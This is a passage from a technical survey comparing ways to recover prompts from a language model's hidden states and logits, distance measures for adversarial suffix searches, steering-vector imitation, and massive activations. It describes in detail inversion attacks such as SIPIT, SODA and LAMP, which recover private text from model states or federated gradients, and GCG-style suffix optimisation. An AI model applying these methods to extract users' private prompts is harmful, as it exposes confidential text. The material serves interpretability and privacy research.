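The most frequent failures were very common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Of the 542 wrong tokens in the baseline run, 417 should have been tokens that begin with a space, which in GPT-2 usually marks the start of a word. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this pattern to the embedding table, where common function words lie so close together that a small error in the stand-in can put the wrong word first. Names, technical terms and digits are farther from their neighbors.

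This explanation is plausible, but the counts are weak evidence for it. Common words would appear often among the failures even if every token were equally hard to recover, because they appear often in the text. Only about 149 of the 450 prompts failed, so at most about 149 of the 542 wrong tokens were the first mistake in their prompt. The other 390 or so came after a mistake, when the algorithm had to match the target from the wrong preceding text. A better test would compare failure rates for different kinds of token, counting only first mistakes.

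### Using the error to check a recovery

After choosing each token, one can run it through the model and measure how far its state is from the target. Słowikowski and Majewski summed this error along each of 2,000 prompts. For correct recoveries, the total stayed around $10^{-11}$, which is rounding error. For incorrect ones, it jumped at the first wrong token and kept rising. By the end of the prompt, it was about ten orders of magnitude higher.

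One can therefore check a recovery without having the original text. A search that maximizes an activation can't be checked this way, because nobody knows the maximum. The check requires the same model weights and nearly the same arithmetic as the run that produced the target. Noise in the target would raise the error of correct recoveries too, but with a gap of ten orders of magnitude, the check would tolerate a lot of noise.

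Słowikowski and Majewski present this check as a benefit of keeping the stand-in continuous until the end. I think this gives the continuous search too much credit, because the check only needs a real token and a forward pass. SIPIT makes the same comparison for every token it tests. The continuous search does add a record of the optimization, such as how the correct token's rank changes from step to step.

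SIPIT also did better in a direct comparison on 100 C4 prompts, recovering all of them at 0.65 seconds per token. The baseline setting recovered 73% at 17.8 seconds per token, and the high-accuracy setting recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token.

SIPIT is faster because it tests real tokens early and stops at the first match. It is more accurate partly because it keeps testing tokens until one matches. When no candidate passes in step 5, the other algorithm accepts the nearest token even though the error already shows that it is wrong. Testing the rest of the vocabulary at that point should fix such mistakes, but would require more forward passes on the hardest tokens.

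### Two different distances

The GPT-2 experiments use one distance to compare hidden states and another to rank candidate tokens. For the ranking in step 4, Słowikowski and Majewski compared cosine similarity, the dot product and ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. They chose ℓ1 because it kept the correct token nearest the top of the list at positions where the algorithm had made a mistake.

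The choice of measure can change which token ranks higher. Suppose the stand-in is (1, 1), and two tokens have embeddings (1.1, 1) and (3, 3). Their ℓ1 distances from the stand-in are 0.1 and 4, so the first token ranks higher by ℓ1 distance. The second ranks higher by dot product because its embedding is longer, and by cosine similarity because its embedding points in exactly the same direction as the stand-in.

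This comparison covers only distances in the embedding table. The score against the target hidden state was always mean squared error, so the result is no evidence about whether cosine or squared error works better for matching hidden states.

The difference between those two scores may also be small here, depending on where the target state was read. The paper doesn't specify whether this was before or after GPT-2's final LayerNorm. In the widely used implementation documented in Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2*, the model applies this LayerNorm before returning its last hidden state, so anyone using the standard output gets a normalized state. (The states that it returns for earlier layers don't go through the final LayerNorm.)

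Without the learned gains and shifts, every normalized state $h$ and target $t$ would have length $\sqrt{768}$, and

$$\|h - t\|^2 = 2 \cdot 768\,\big(1 - \cos(h, t)\big).$$

Without the gains and shifts, squared error would rank prompts exactly as cosine similarity does. The shifts cancel in $h - t$, but the gains make some coordinates count more than others.

A normalized target also doesn't fully determine the stand-in. The stand-in has 768 adjustable coordinates, but LayerNorm fixes the mean and length of its output before the gains are applied, so the target imposes only 766 independent conditions. There is usually a two-dimensional surface of stand-ins that fit almost perfectly, and the correct embedding is one point on it. This might help explain why some stand-ins reached a low error and still led to the wrong token. Słowikowski and Majewski suspect flat regions of this general kind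 but don't test where they come from.

### When only the last state is available

The injectivity theorem applies to the last token's state alone, so that state is enough to identify the whole prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues tested this with 10,000 Wikipedia passages, each followed by the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox. The next word was "dog" every time, but the last-token states were still distinct. A GPT-2 Small state also has enough capacity for a short prompt, since it takes up 24,576 bits in 32-bit numbers and ten arbitrary tokens need only about 156.

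Finding the prompt from the last state alone is much harder, though, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. The error shows which token is wrong when there is a state for every position, but the last state gives only one error for the whole prompt, and correcting one of several wrong tokens may not reduce it.

The closest evidence comes from *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025), which recovered prompts from next-token logits. In the Hugging Face code, GPT-2's logits are a fixed linear function of the final normalized state. There are 50,257 logits and the state has only 768 coordinates, so the full set of logits should determine the state, and the two targets contain essentially the same information. The scores still differ, because the paper compares next-token probabilities instead of the state's coordinates.

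Their algorithm, SODA, works on all positions at once. It keeps a weighted mixture of tokens at each position and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. At every step, it tests the prompt made of the highest-weighted tokens. If it hasn't succeeded after a set number of steps, it starts again from random weights. The table shows how often it recovered random token sequences from GPT-2 Small, with 1,000 sequences of each length and up to 100,000 steps per sequence.

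| Tokens in the prompt | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recovery | 99.9% | 99.3% | 93.7% | 76.2% | 29.4% | 12.9% | 1.3% | 0.2% |

By contrast, SIPIT recovered random 100-token sequences perfectly when it had a state for every position. It recovered them faster than it recovered ordinary sentences.

SODA recovers natural text more often than random tokens. On TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, it recovered 95.7% of excerpts from such stories and 79.5% of random sequences, both averaged over lengths from 1 to 10 tokens. With 100 different starting points, it recovered some sentences of up to 17 tokens. The 0.2% in the table therefore probably underestimates the recovery rate for ordinary ten-token sentences.

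Another approach is to train a separate model to guess the prompt. *Language Model Inversion* introduced this method in 2023. It used next-token probabilities and often recovered text similar to the prompt, sometimes the exact prompt. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) used probabilities from several steps of generation, which in one case raised exact recovery from 17% to 60%.

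Once SODA had the full logits, outputs from later positions didn't help. In 1,000 search steps, it recovered 99.9% of prompts of up to three tokens from one output position and 94.1% from 100. Each state after the end of the prompt depends on all the prompt's tokens, so these states don't divide the problem into smaller ones as the states within the prompt do.

Skapars and colleagues also tested GCG on the random sequences for TinyStories-33M, with a similar amount of computing time. It recovered 11.8% of the sequences exactly, compared with SODA's 79.5%. It put 29.1% of the tokens in the right positions, so it sometimes recovered part of a sequence without finding the rest.

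The final error remained a reliable check on success. In tests with short prompts and full logits, SODA never reached zero error with a prompt other than the original, even when it searched for the wrong number of tokens. A failed search is much harder to interpret. The right prompt may have a different length, the search may have missed it, or, if the target is an artificial state, there may be no prompt that produces it.

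## Squared error against cosine: suffixes that make a model answer in German

Steering produces artificial hidden states by adding a vector to the residual stream while the model runs. Adding a vector that represents answering in German, for example, makes the model start to answer in German. In a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) used a token search to look for suffixes with the same effect. Suffixes that minimized squared error to the steered state worked much better than suffixes from a cosine search.

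### Length and angle

Let $a$ be the hidden state that a prompt produces, $t$ the target state and $\theta$ the angle between them. Expanding the squared error, then adding and subtracting $2\|a\|\|t\|$, gives

$$\|a-t\|^2 = \|a\|^2 + \|t\|^2 - 2\|a\|\|t\|\cos\theta = (\|a\|-\|t\|)^2 + 2\|a\|\|t\|(1-\cos\theta).$$

The first term of the result is the mismatch in length and the second is the mismatch in angle. If every state has the same length, as with GPT-2's normalized states without their gains, squared error and cosine rank prompts identically. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) makes the same point for vectors of length 1.

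The angle term also contains $\|a\|$, so a search can lower it by making the state shorter. Suppose the target has length 10.

| Candidate | Length | Angle to target | Length term | Angle term | Squared error | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60° | 0 | 100 | 100 | **0.50** |
| B | 4 | 66° | 36 | 47 | 83 | 0.41 |
| C | 5 | 60° | 25 | 50 | **75** | **0.50** |

B is worse than A in both length and angle, but has a lower squared error. At a fixed acute angle $\theta$ to the target $t$, the length that minimizes squared error is $\|t\|\cos\theta$. This is half the target's length at 60° and 98% of it at 10°, so the bias toward short states mostly disappears once the search reaches small angles.

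### The gradients

For squared error and cosine, the gradients with respect to $a$ are

$$\nabla_a \|a-t\|^2 = 2(a-t), \qquad \nabla_a \cos\theta = \frac{1}{\|a\|}\left(\frac{t}{\|t\|} - \cos\theta\,\frac{a}{\|a\|}\right).$$

Like the gradient after LayerNorm, the cosine gradient is perpendicular to $a$ and shrinks as $a$ gets longer, with length $\sin\theta/\|a\|$. *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025) shows that this slows training on cosine similarity, because each step lengthens the vector and so shrinks the next gradient. A token search doesn't have this problem, since it swaps tokens instead of adjusting the hidden state directly.

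The negative gradient of squared error with respect to the state $a$ is $2(t-a)$. Its component perpendicular to $a$ has length $2\|t\|\sin\theta$ and points the same way as the cosine gradient. Its component along $a$ is $2(\|t\|\cos\theta - \|a\|)$, and only this component can make the two scores shortlist different tokens at a single layer and position.

For example, let $a = (4, 3)$ and $t = (10, 0)$. At $a$, the negative gradient of squared error is $(12, -6)$ and the gradient of cosine similarity is $(0.072, -0.096)$. A token swap that only lengthens $a$ moves it along $(0.8, 0.6)$, which initially reduces squared error by 6 per unit of movement but doesn't change cosine similarity.

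Squared error is the better choice when the target's length carries information and the search can get close to the target, as when recovering a text from its own hidden states. *LM-SPT* (2025), a paper on turning speech into tokens, makes a similar case for squared error in training. When one network learns to copy another's features, a cosine loss doesn't correct differences in length, and the copied features are distributed less like the originals.

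Cosine is safer when the target's length is arbitrary, as it is for an average over texts. Differences between the texts partly cancel, which shortens the average. For example, the states $(3, 4)$ and $(3, -4)$ both have length 5, but their average, $(3, 0)$, has length 3. A search on squared error would favor unusually short states only because averaging shortened the target.

### The German experiment

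Akar made the steering vector from Dolly, a dataset of instructions with answers. It is a difference of means between German examples and their English counterparts, with a separate vector for each layer. For each test prompt, the search, ActGCG, then works as follows:

1. Run the prompt without a suffix and add $\alpha$ times the steering vector at the chat-template tokens, which are the fixed tokens between the user's text and the model's answer. Record the resulting hidden states at four layers. In Gemma-2-2B, these are layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 of 26.
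2. Add a suffix of 20 tokens to the user's text, starting with a row of x's.
3. Run GCG for 250 steps with 512 candidates per step, minimizing the squared error to the recorded states, summed over the template tokens and the four layers.
4. Let the model answer the prompt with the finished suffix and no steering vector, and check the language of the answer with a language-detection program.

The template tokens are convenient because they are the same for every prompt and come directly before the answer. Akar tried several values of $\alpha$ and settled on 2.

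The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B on 30 English prompts. In the last row, GCG maximized the probability of a German opening sentence in the output instead of targeting an activation.

| Method | German answers | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector added at the template tokens, no suffix | 27 | 90.0% | 74–97% |
| Suffix: squared error to the steered states | 26 | **86.7%** | 70–95% |
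| Suffix: cosine with the steering direction, template tokens | 16 | 53.3% | 36–70% |
| Suffix: cosine with the steering direction, last token | 12 | 40.0% | 25–58% |
| Suffix: probability of a German opening | 11 | 36.7% | 22–54% |

The intervals are Wilson intervals calculated from the counts. They include uncertainty from the small number of prompts but not from the randomness of the search, and each comparison used one seed.

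The gap between 26 and 16 is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of prompts. Both searches used the same 30 prompts, which allows a paired comparison. Even if cosine succeeded on all four prompts where squared error failed, squared error would have been the only one to succeed on 14 of the 18 prompts where the results differed (two-sided p-value of about 0.03).

The randomness of the search is harder to rule out. With $\alpha = 1$, switching the model from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers raised the German answers from 16 to 21, which Akar considers within the variation between seeds. A gap of 10 is twice as large, but repeating both searches with several seeds would make the comparison much more convincing.

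The gap between squared error and cosine could also depend on the model, since the cosine search ran only on Gemma-2-2B. The search that aimed for a German opening did much worse than squared error on Gemma, but on Qwen3-1.7B it reached 83.3%, against 96.7% for squared error. German was the easier of the thesis's two behaviors, and the match was weaker for the other behavior.

### Two changes at once

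Akar concludes that the cosine objective is weaker than squared error. But the two searches also had different targets, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the distance measure.

The cosine rows use Steering-SSR, a method by Winninger, Addad and Kapusta. At each layer, its loss is the squared difference between a desired cosine and the cosine between $a$ and the steering direction $v$. Unlike ActGCG's target, $t = h + \alpha v$, this loss doesn't include $h$, the prompt's hidden state at the same token without a suffix.

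As a two-dimensional example, let $h = (0, 10)$ and $\alpha v = (4, 0)$, so the steered state is $t = (4, 10)$.

| State | Squared error to t | Cosine with v |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 10), the steered state | **0** | 0.37 |
| (3, 9) | 2 | 0.32 |
| (9, 2) | 89 | **0.98** |

The steered state has a cosine of only 0.37 with the steering direction. A search that maximizes this cosine would select $(9, 2)$, which has lost most of the second coordinate. In a real model, the lost part could include the user's question.

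Setting the desired cosine to 0.37 would avoid this in the example. Akar lists $\alpha = 2.0$ for the comparison with Steering-SSR. If that number also set the desired cosine, no state could reach it, and the search would have kept pushing the cosine higher.

A cleaner experiment would keep $t$ as the target and change only the distance, using $\cos(a, t)$ in place of $\|a-t\|^2$. Akar recorded the cosine with $t$ during some searches but didn't use it as the search objective.

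Another objective worth testing is $\cos(a-h, v)$, the cosine between the change that the suffix causes and the steering vector. Squared error to the steered state already compares these two vectors, because $a - t = (a-h) - \alpha v$. The cosine version would depend only on the direction of the change, not its size.

### Studies that change only the distance

Some studies of other problems do change only the distance measure. Two of them are about training, where the loss changes a model's weights instead of its prompt.

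*Don't Retrain, Align* (2026) converts an ordinary language model into a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens. During the conversion, an extra loss keeps the new model's hidden states close to the old model's. When this loss used cosine, the new model solved 18.0% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark on the first attempt, and 12.0% when it used L2 distance. The paper attributes this to differences in the length of the hidden states across layers and tokens, which can dominate L2. However, changing the distance also changes how strong the extra loss is relative to the main one, so part of the gain could come from a better balance between them.

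*Seeing Beyond Words* (2025) trains a language model to predict representations of images. The model averaged 51.7 on the paper's visual benchmarks when trained with a cosine loss and 49.1 with smooth L1, which behaves like squared error for small differences and absolute error for large ones.

The closest case to a token search is *LAMP* (Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2022), which recovers text from gradients. In federated learning, a user's device computes a gradient on private text and sends only the gradient to a server. The server can search for text that produces the same gradient. LAMP does this by optimizing continuous embeddings and regularly trying to reorder the words.

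The combined loss in the table is the L2 distance plus a weighted sum of absolute differences. The scores are ROUGE-1, which measures how many of the right words the search recovered, regardless of order. All rows use BERT and a dataset of short English sentences.

| Setting | Cosine | Combined L2 and L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient from one sentence | **89.6** | 87.5 |
| One sentence, model already fine-tuned on the task | **85.8** | 40.3 |
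| Gradient averaged over four sentences | 55.2 | **66.2** |
| One sentence, with strong noise added to the gradient | 27.7 | **69.6** |

L2 distance alone scored 69.4 in the first setting, well below both. Balunović and colleagues conclude that no loss is best in every setting. They think cosine works well for small gradients because it ignores their length, which would fit its large lead on the fine-tuned model.

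*See through Gradients* (2021), by contrast, recovers images from gradients and finds that L2 matches the true gradient better than cosine does.

So there is no general rule that applies to token search, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of searches for hidden states in which only the distance measure differs. Akar's result is good evidence that ActGCG works better than Steering-SSR on one model, but only weak evidence that squared error works better than cosine.

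### Weighting across layers

ActGCG adds up squared errors from four layers, and hidden states usually get longer with depth. A layer with long states therefore counts for more, even if its relative error is no larger. Suppose the target states at four layers have lengths 50, 100, 200 and 400, and the search is off by 10% at each.

| Length of the target state | Error | Squared error | Share of the loss |
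|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 25 | 1% |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 5% |
| 200 | 20 | 400 | 19% |
| 400 | 40 | 1,600 | **75%** |

A token that removed all the error at the first of these layers would improve the search score by 25, less than the roughly 32 from reducing the last layer's error from 10% to 9.9%. In effect, the search optimizes the last layer, with some influence from the third.

This weighting may be acceptable if the last of the four layers matters most for the answer, but the researcher should choose it deliberately. It also affects token positions whose states differ in length. Within a layer, a few very large coordinates can dominate the score under either squared error or cosine.

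One solution is to divide each layer's squared error by $\|t\|^2$, so that equal relative errors count equally. Another is to divide by $\|\alpha v\|^2$, the squared length of the shift that steering adds. The plain prompt without a suffix then scores exactly 1 at every layer, and a suffix that scores above 1 puts the activations farther from the target than the plain prompt does. Akar instead plots the loss relative to its value at the start of the search, when the suffix is a row of x's. This shows that the search made progress, but not whether it covered most of the distance from the plain prompt to the steered state.

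Averaging cosines over layers also gives each layer the same range, but equal weights aren't always better. This might be why cosine performed so badly with noise in LAMP. If the noise is equally strong in every layer, it obscures the layers with small gradients first, and a cosine loss still counts those layers as much as the others. They contribute little to an L2 loss.

### Steered states that no prompt produces

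The loss will almost certainly never reach zero, however one weights the layers. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same hidden state as steering. They extend the proof that different prompts give different states. The possible prompts produce only a finite set of points in activation space, and adding a steering vector to one of them has probability zero of landing on another. The result covers difference-of-means vectors like Akar's.

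The theorem doesn't establish how close a prompt can get to the steered state, a question Mishra and colleagues leave to future work. It also doesn't contradict Akar's results, because a prompt can make the model answer in German without reproducing that state exactly.

But the experiments accompanying the proof suggest that a prompt whose activations are close to the steered ones may not reproduce the effect of steering. Mishra and colleagues steered three small models at every token position, then ran SIPIT, an algorithm that recovers text from hidden states, on the steered states. It found no match even for the first token. When they took the nearest token at each position anyway, they mostly got the original prompt back, and the model's answer to it showed no sign of steering. However, SIPIT only considers prompts of the same length as the original.

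They also put up to 64 examples of steered answers in front of a test prompt. With 32 or more examples, the model behaved more like the steered model. But its hidden states were farther from the steered ones than with no examples, so a search on squared error would have rejected these prompts.

### Continuous suffixes

To see how much the restriction to real tokens raises the loss, Akar replaced the 20 suffix tokens with continuous vectors and optimized them directly for the same loss. The vectors reached lower losses than any suffix made of tokens.

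| Model | Strength α | Real tokens | Continuous vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 53.3% | 96.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 | 96.7% | 70.0% |

On Gemma, a steering strength of 1 was evidently enough to produce German when the search could match the target closely. Real tokens may need a strength of 2 because they move the activations only part of the way to the target, so a more distant target moves the activations farther in the right direction. If so, the best $\alpha$ for a token search depends on how closely the search can match its target, as well as on the steering vector.

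On Qwen with $\alpha = 2$, the closer match gave fewer German answers because the model often returned nothing. Akar suspects the steering vector was too strong there. The suffix of real tokens may have worked better because it matched the target less well.

Akar then replaced each continuous vector with the token whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to it. None of the resulting suffixes produced a German answer. Qu and colleagues explain that this kind of conversion fails because it finds tokens that are close to the continuous vectors in embedding space, rather than tokens that produce similar activations. Their method checks tokens against the activations, which Akar didn't try.

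Continuous vectors can also grow much longer than any real embedding. Balunović and colleagues saw this in LAMP and added a penalty that keeps the vectors' average length near that of real embeddings. Without the penalty, the share of correctly recovered word pairs (ROUGE-2) fell from 51.9 to 38.0.

### Prefixes and rewritten suffixes

Unlike a suffix, a prefix can change the hidden states of the user's text, so Akar also searched for prefixes and tried two targets on Gemma-2-2B. One target included only the template tokens, and the other also included the tokens of the user's text, with the steering vector added there too.

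| Target for the prefix | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template tokens only | 16.7% | 60.0% | **66.7%** |
| User's text and template tokens | 23.3% | 33.3% | 30.0% |

Matching more of the steered run made the prefix less effective at the two higher strengths. This may be partly because the loss sums the errors over all positions. If the user's text has 40 tokens, the template has 5, and every token has the same error, the template tokens contribute only 11% of the loss, although they are closest to the answer. Even the best prefix did worse than the suffix.

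Loss was most weakly related to behavior when Akar searched for a single suffix that works on many prompts. Akar optimized the suffix on 20 prompts and tested it on 30 others. In a second version, a larger language model rewrote the suffix as readable text after 125 of the 250 steps, and the search continued from the rewritten suffix.

For Gemma-2-2B, rewriting by GPT-5.5 raised the share of German answers on the new prompts from 73.3% to 96.7%. The loss jumped at the rewrite and then fell to about the same level as without rewriting, so the final loss can't explain most of the improvement.

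One plausible reason is that the rewritten suffix asks for German in words. This would also explain why rewritten suffixes worked on 100% of the test prompts when Akar moved them to Gemma-2-9B, a larger model. Without rewriting, the suffix worked there on only 5% of the training prompts. A readable request should work on almost any model, but there is no particular reason to expect this of a string of tokens that fits one model's activations. The choice of rewriter and the timing also mattered. With Llama-3.1-8B as the rewriter, the success rate on Gemma-2-2B was 83.3%, but when Llama rewrote the suffix only after the last step, none of the answers were in German.

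Akar also started the search for single prompts from "Please answer in German". On Gemma-2-2B, the finished suffixes produced German answers 86.7% of the time, the same rate as suffixes that started from x's. On the two Qwen models, they did slightly worse than those from x's. Akar gives no baseline for the same request without a search. If the models usually answer in German when given that request, the search made the prompt less effective even though it lowered the loss.

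A suffix can also do better than its target. The rewritten and continuous suffixes both exceeded the steering vector's own success rate, 90.0% on Gemma-2-2B, which Akar describes as a cap on the method. The differences are only one or two prompts, so they could be chance, but there is no reason to expect a strict cap, because the model can still attend to the suffix while it writes its answer. The suffix can therefore influence the answer without going through the template tokens, and the loss doesn't measure that influence.

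## A few very large coordinates: massive activations and distance scores

Squared error and cosine both sum contributions from every coordinate, so one coordinate that is much larger than the rest can decide either score. Trained transformers have such coordinates. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen et al., 2024) defines a massive activation as a value in a hidden state whose size is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median.

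### Where they are and how large

Hidden states in LLaMA2-7B have 4,096 coordinates. Massive activations occur only in coordinates 1415 and 2533, whatever the input, and only at a few tokens, mainly the first. In one short text, the largest activation was 2,622 and the median activation was about 0.2. Massive activations appear suddenly in the output of layer 2, stay almost the same until layer 30 of 32, and then shrink. LLaMA2-13B has them in coordinates 2100 and 4743, starting at layer 4.

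For newer models, *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) ran the same 5,000 texts through 27 open models. The table shows eight of them. Each row gives a very large activation, the median of the hidden state that contains it, and their ratio.

| Model | Large activation | Median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 | 5.00 | 2,650 |
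| Qwen3-1.7B | 14,208 | 4.19 | 3,390 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | 5,630 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,992 | 50.5 | 59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1,656 | 1.50 | 1,100 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,300 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,240 |

Chen and colleagues count 20 of the 24 models in their main comparison as having massive activations. They include Gemma 2 2B, which several of the token searches in earlier sections used, although its listed values give a ratio of only 59, far below the threshold of 1,000. They also include Qwen3.5-27B, whose ratio of 742 is below the threshold too.

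The number of parameters is a poor predictor of peak activation size across model families. Within Qwen3, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, peaked at 1,512, while an ordinary model of similar total size peaked at 35,328. Instruction tuning had much less effect, leaving the peaks in the middle layers almost unchanged in three sizes of Qwen2.5. Measurements on a base model may therefore be a reasonable guide to its chat version.

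### How they arise

The large values usually come from one or two early MLP blocks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, studied Llama and Qwen models and found that such a block adds approximately

$$\lambda_k\,(s \cdot \tilde h)^2$$

to coordinate $k$ at the affected tokens. Here $\tilde h$ is the block's normalized input, $s$ is a direction that all the affected coordinates share, and $\lambda_k$ is a number for each coordinate. If $s \cdot \tilde h$ doubles, all these coordinates receive four times as much, so the ratios between them stay the same. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, trace the trigger to a single coordinate of the block's input, whose position is fixed in each model.

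Most later blocks add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to these coordinates, so the large values persist until blocks near the end cancel them. In Qwen3 8B, they arise in layer 7 of 36 and disappear in the last two layers. A search that reads a middle layer is therefore more likely to encounter them than one that reads the final output. According to Chen and colleagues, the peaks in Gemma and Qwen3.5 instead grow gradually and are often highest in later layers.

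Some training choices reduce massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that normalizing each block's output as well as its input lowered the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and slightly improved perplexity. But output normalization doesn't always keep activations small. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that the output normalization in Gemma 3 produced values above 65,536, too large for float16 to represent.

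*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model in which another group avoided the usual outliers by changing the optimizer. By contrast, *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports a failed attempt to make massive activations unnecessary. The researchers gave small models a separate, protected channel for their answer, but the large coordinate reappeared inside it. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) points out that nearly all the earlier evidence comes from models with standard attention in every layer. Measuring the model being searched is therefore safer than relying on a list of large coordinates from another model.

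### One large coordinate among 4,097

Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 ordinary coordinates, each drawn independently at random with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one extra coordinate that is either 1,000 or 0. The table compares two such states to show how the extra coordinate affects a score.

| Extra coordinate | Ordinary coordinates | Cosine | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in both | Unrelated | 0.00 | 8,192 |
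| 1,000 in both | Unrelated | **0.996** | 8,192 |
| 1,000 in both | Identical | 1.000 | 0 |
| 1,000 in one, 0 in the other | Unrelated | 0.00 | 1,008,192 |
| 1,000 in one, 0 in the other | Identical | 0.06 | **1,000,000** |

When both states have the large coordinate, their cosine is about 0.996 even though their other coordinates don't match. The large coordinate doesn't affect squared error in this case because the two values cancel. When only one state has it, a perfect match on every other coordinate lowers the squared error by less than 1%.

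For a shared coordinate of size $M$ and $n$ ordinary ones, the cosine between otherwise unrelated states is approximately

$$\frac{M^2}{M^2+n}.$$

With $n = 4{,}096$, this is already 0.5 at $M = 64$. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) proves the corresponding limit, that the cosine between two vectors approaches 1 as their large values in the same coordinate grow, and uses it to explain why certain tokens look alike across images.

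If all candidates have the same length and share a coordinate of exactly 1,000, the one whose ordinary coordinates match best still has the highest cosine. But the cosine only rises from 0.996 for an unrelated state to 1 for a perfect match. With a fluency penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, that difference would offset only 0.04 units of cross-entropy, so the penalty would decide almost every comparison.

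Rounding can also erase the differences. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that has no values between about 0.996 and 1. If the search stores its cosine in that format, an unrelated state and a perfect match get neighboring values, and many candidates in between are tied. Float16 has finer steps, but squared error can overflow, because a difference of 256 in one coordinate gives a square above the format's maximum. Computing the score in 32-bit numbers avoids both problems.

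Normalization limits the large coordinate but makes the others much smaller. In the example, the root mean square of a state rises from about 1 to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1{,}000^2 + 4{,}096}{4{,}097}} \approx 15.7.$$

After RMSNorm, the large coordinate is about 63.9, just below the maximum of 64.0, and a typical coordinate falls from 1 to 0.064. LayerNorm gives almost the same result because the mean it subtracts is only about 0.24.

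A very large coordinate also limits projection searches. For a random direction of length 1, it typically contributes about 1 to the normalized projection, and this contribution is the same for every prompt that has the large coordinate. The other coordinates together vary by only about 0.064, so a search can improve the projection only slightly. Sun, Canziani and colleagues saw the same compression in LLaMA2-7B, where the cosine similarity between the states of different affected tokens approached 1 after the block that creates the large values.

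### Small relative changes

In real models, massive activations are nearly constant, but even small relative changes in them can dominate squared error. Sun, Chen and colleagues measured them across 100 sequences and found that the two largest in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, with standard deviations of 141.0 and 83.0.

If two states vary independently by these amounts, the two coordinates add on average

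$$2(141^2 + 83^2) \approx 53{,}500$$

to the squared error. The median coordinate has a standard deviation of about 0.3. If that is typical of the other 4,094 coordinates, they add only about 740 even when the two states are otherwise unrelated. A search could then improve its score far more by adjusting the massive activations than by matching everything else.

Cosine should be less sensitive to this variation. Both standard deviations are 5.5% of their means, which fits the finding that the large coordinates grow and shrink together. If they do, the state's length changes by several percent while its direction barely changes.

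The variation can also affect a difference of means. If a researcher averaged the states at a token with massive activations over 100 texts on each side, the resulting direction would have a sampling error of about 20 in its largest coordinate. The sampling errors in all the ordinary coordinates together would have a length of about 3. The direction could therefore mostly reflect which texts happened to be in the sample.

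Rounding also adds error. Near 696,320, the value for Gemma 3 27B in the first table, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are 4,096 apart. If two states differ by one such step in that coordinate, it adds as much squared error as about 17,000 coordinates that each differ by the median of 31.2.

### Coordinates that are large at most tokens

Massive activations matter mainly to searches that read one of the few tokens where they occur. Some other coordinates are less extreme but large at most tokens, so reading a different position doesn't avoid them. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) uses the term "rogue dimensions" for coordinates that dominate similarity measures.

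They split the cosine of two states $u$ and $v$ into one term per coordinate, $u_i v_i / (\|u\|\|v\|)$, and averaged the terms over 500,000 random pairs of tokens. Then they removed the top coordinates and checked how well the remaining cosine predicted the original one. The last two columns give the share of the variation in the original cosine that the remaining cosine explained.

| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share from top coordinate | Explained without top one | Explained without top three |
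|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.64 | 28% | 97% | 35% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |

A coordinate can raise every cosine without affecting the ranking much. In GPT-2's last layer, the top coordinate contributes 76% of the average cosine, but the cosine computed without it still explains 82% of the variation in the original cosines. Removing two more coordinates lowers that to 23%, so those two affect which pairs look similar much more than the top one does. In BERT's layer 11, a single coordinate both raises the average cosine and strongly affects the ranking. Timkey and van Schijndel reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance.

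Whether rogue dimensions and massive activations share coordinates depends on the model. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) shows that in GPT-2 Medium the same coordinates are large at every position and most extreme at the first. In LLaMA2, Sun, Chen and colleagues found no overlap between the coordinates with massive activations and those that are moderately large at many tokens.

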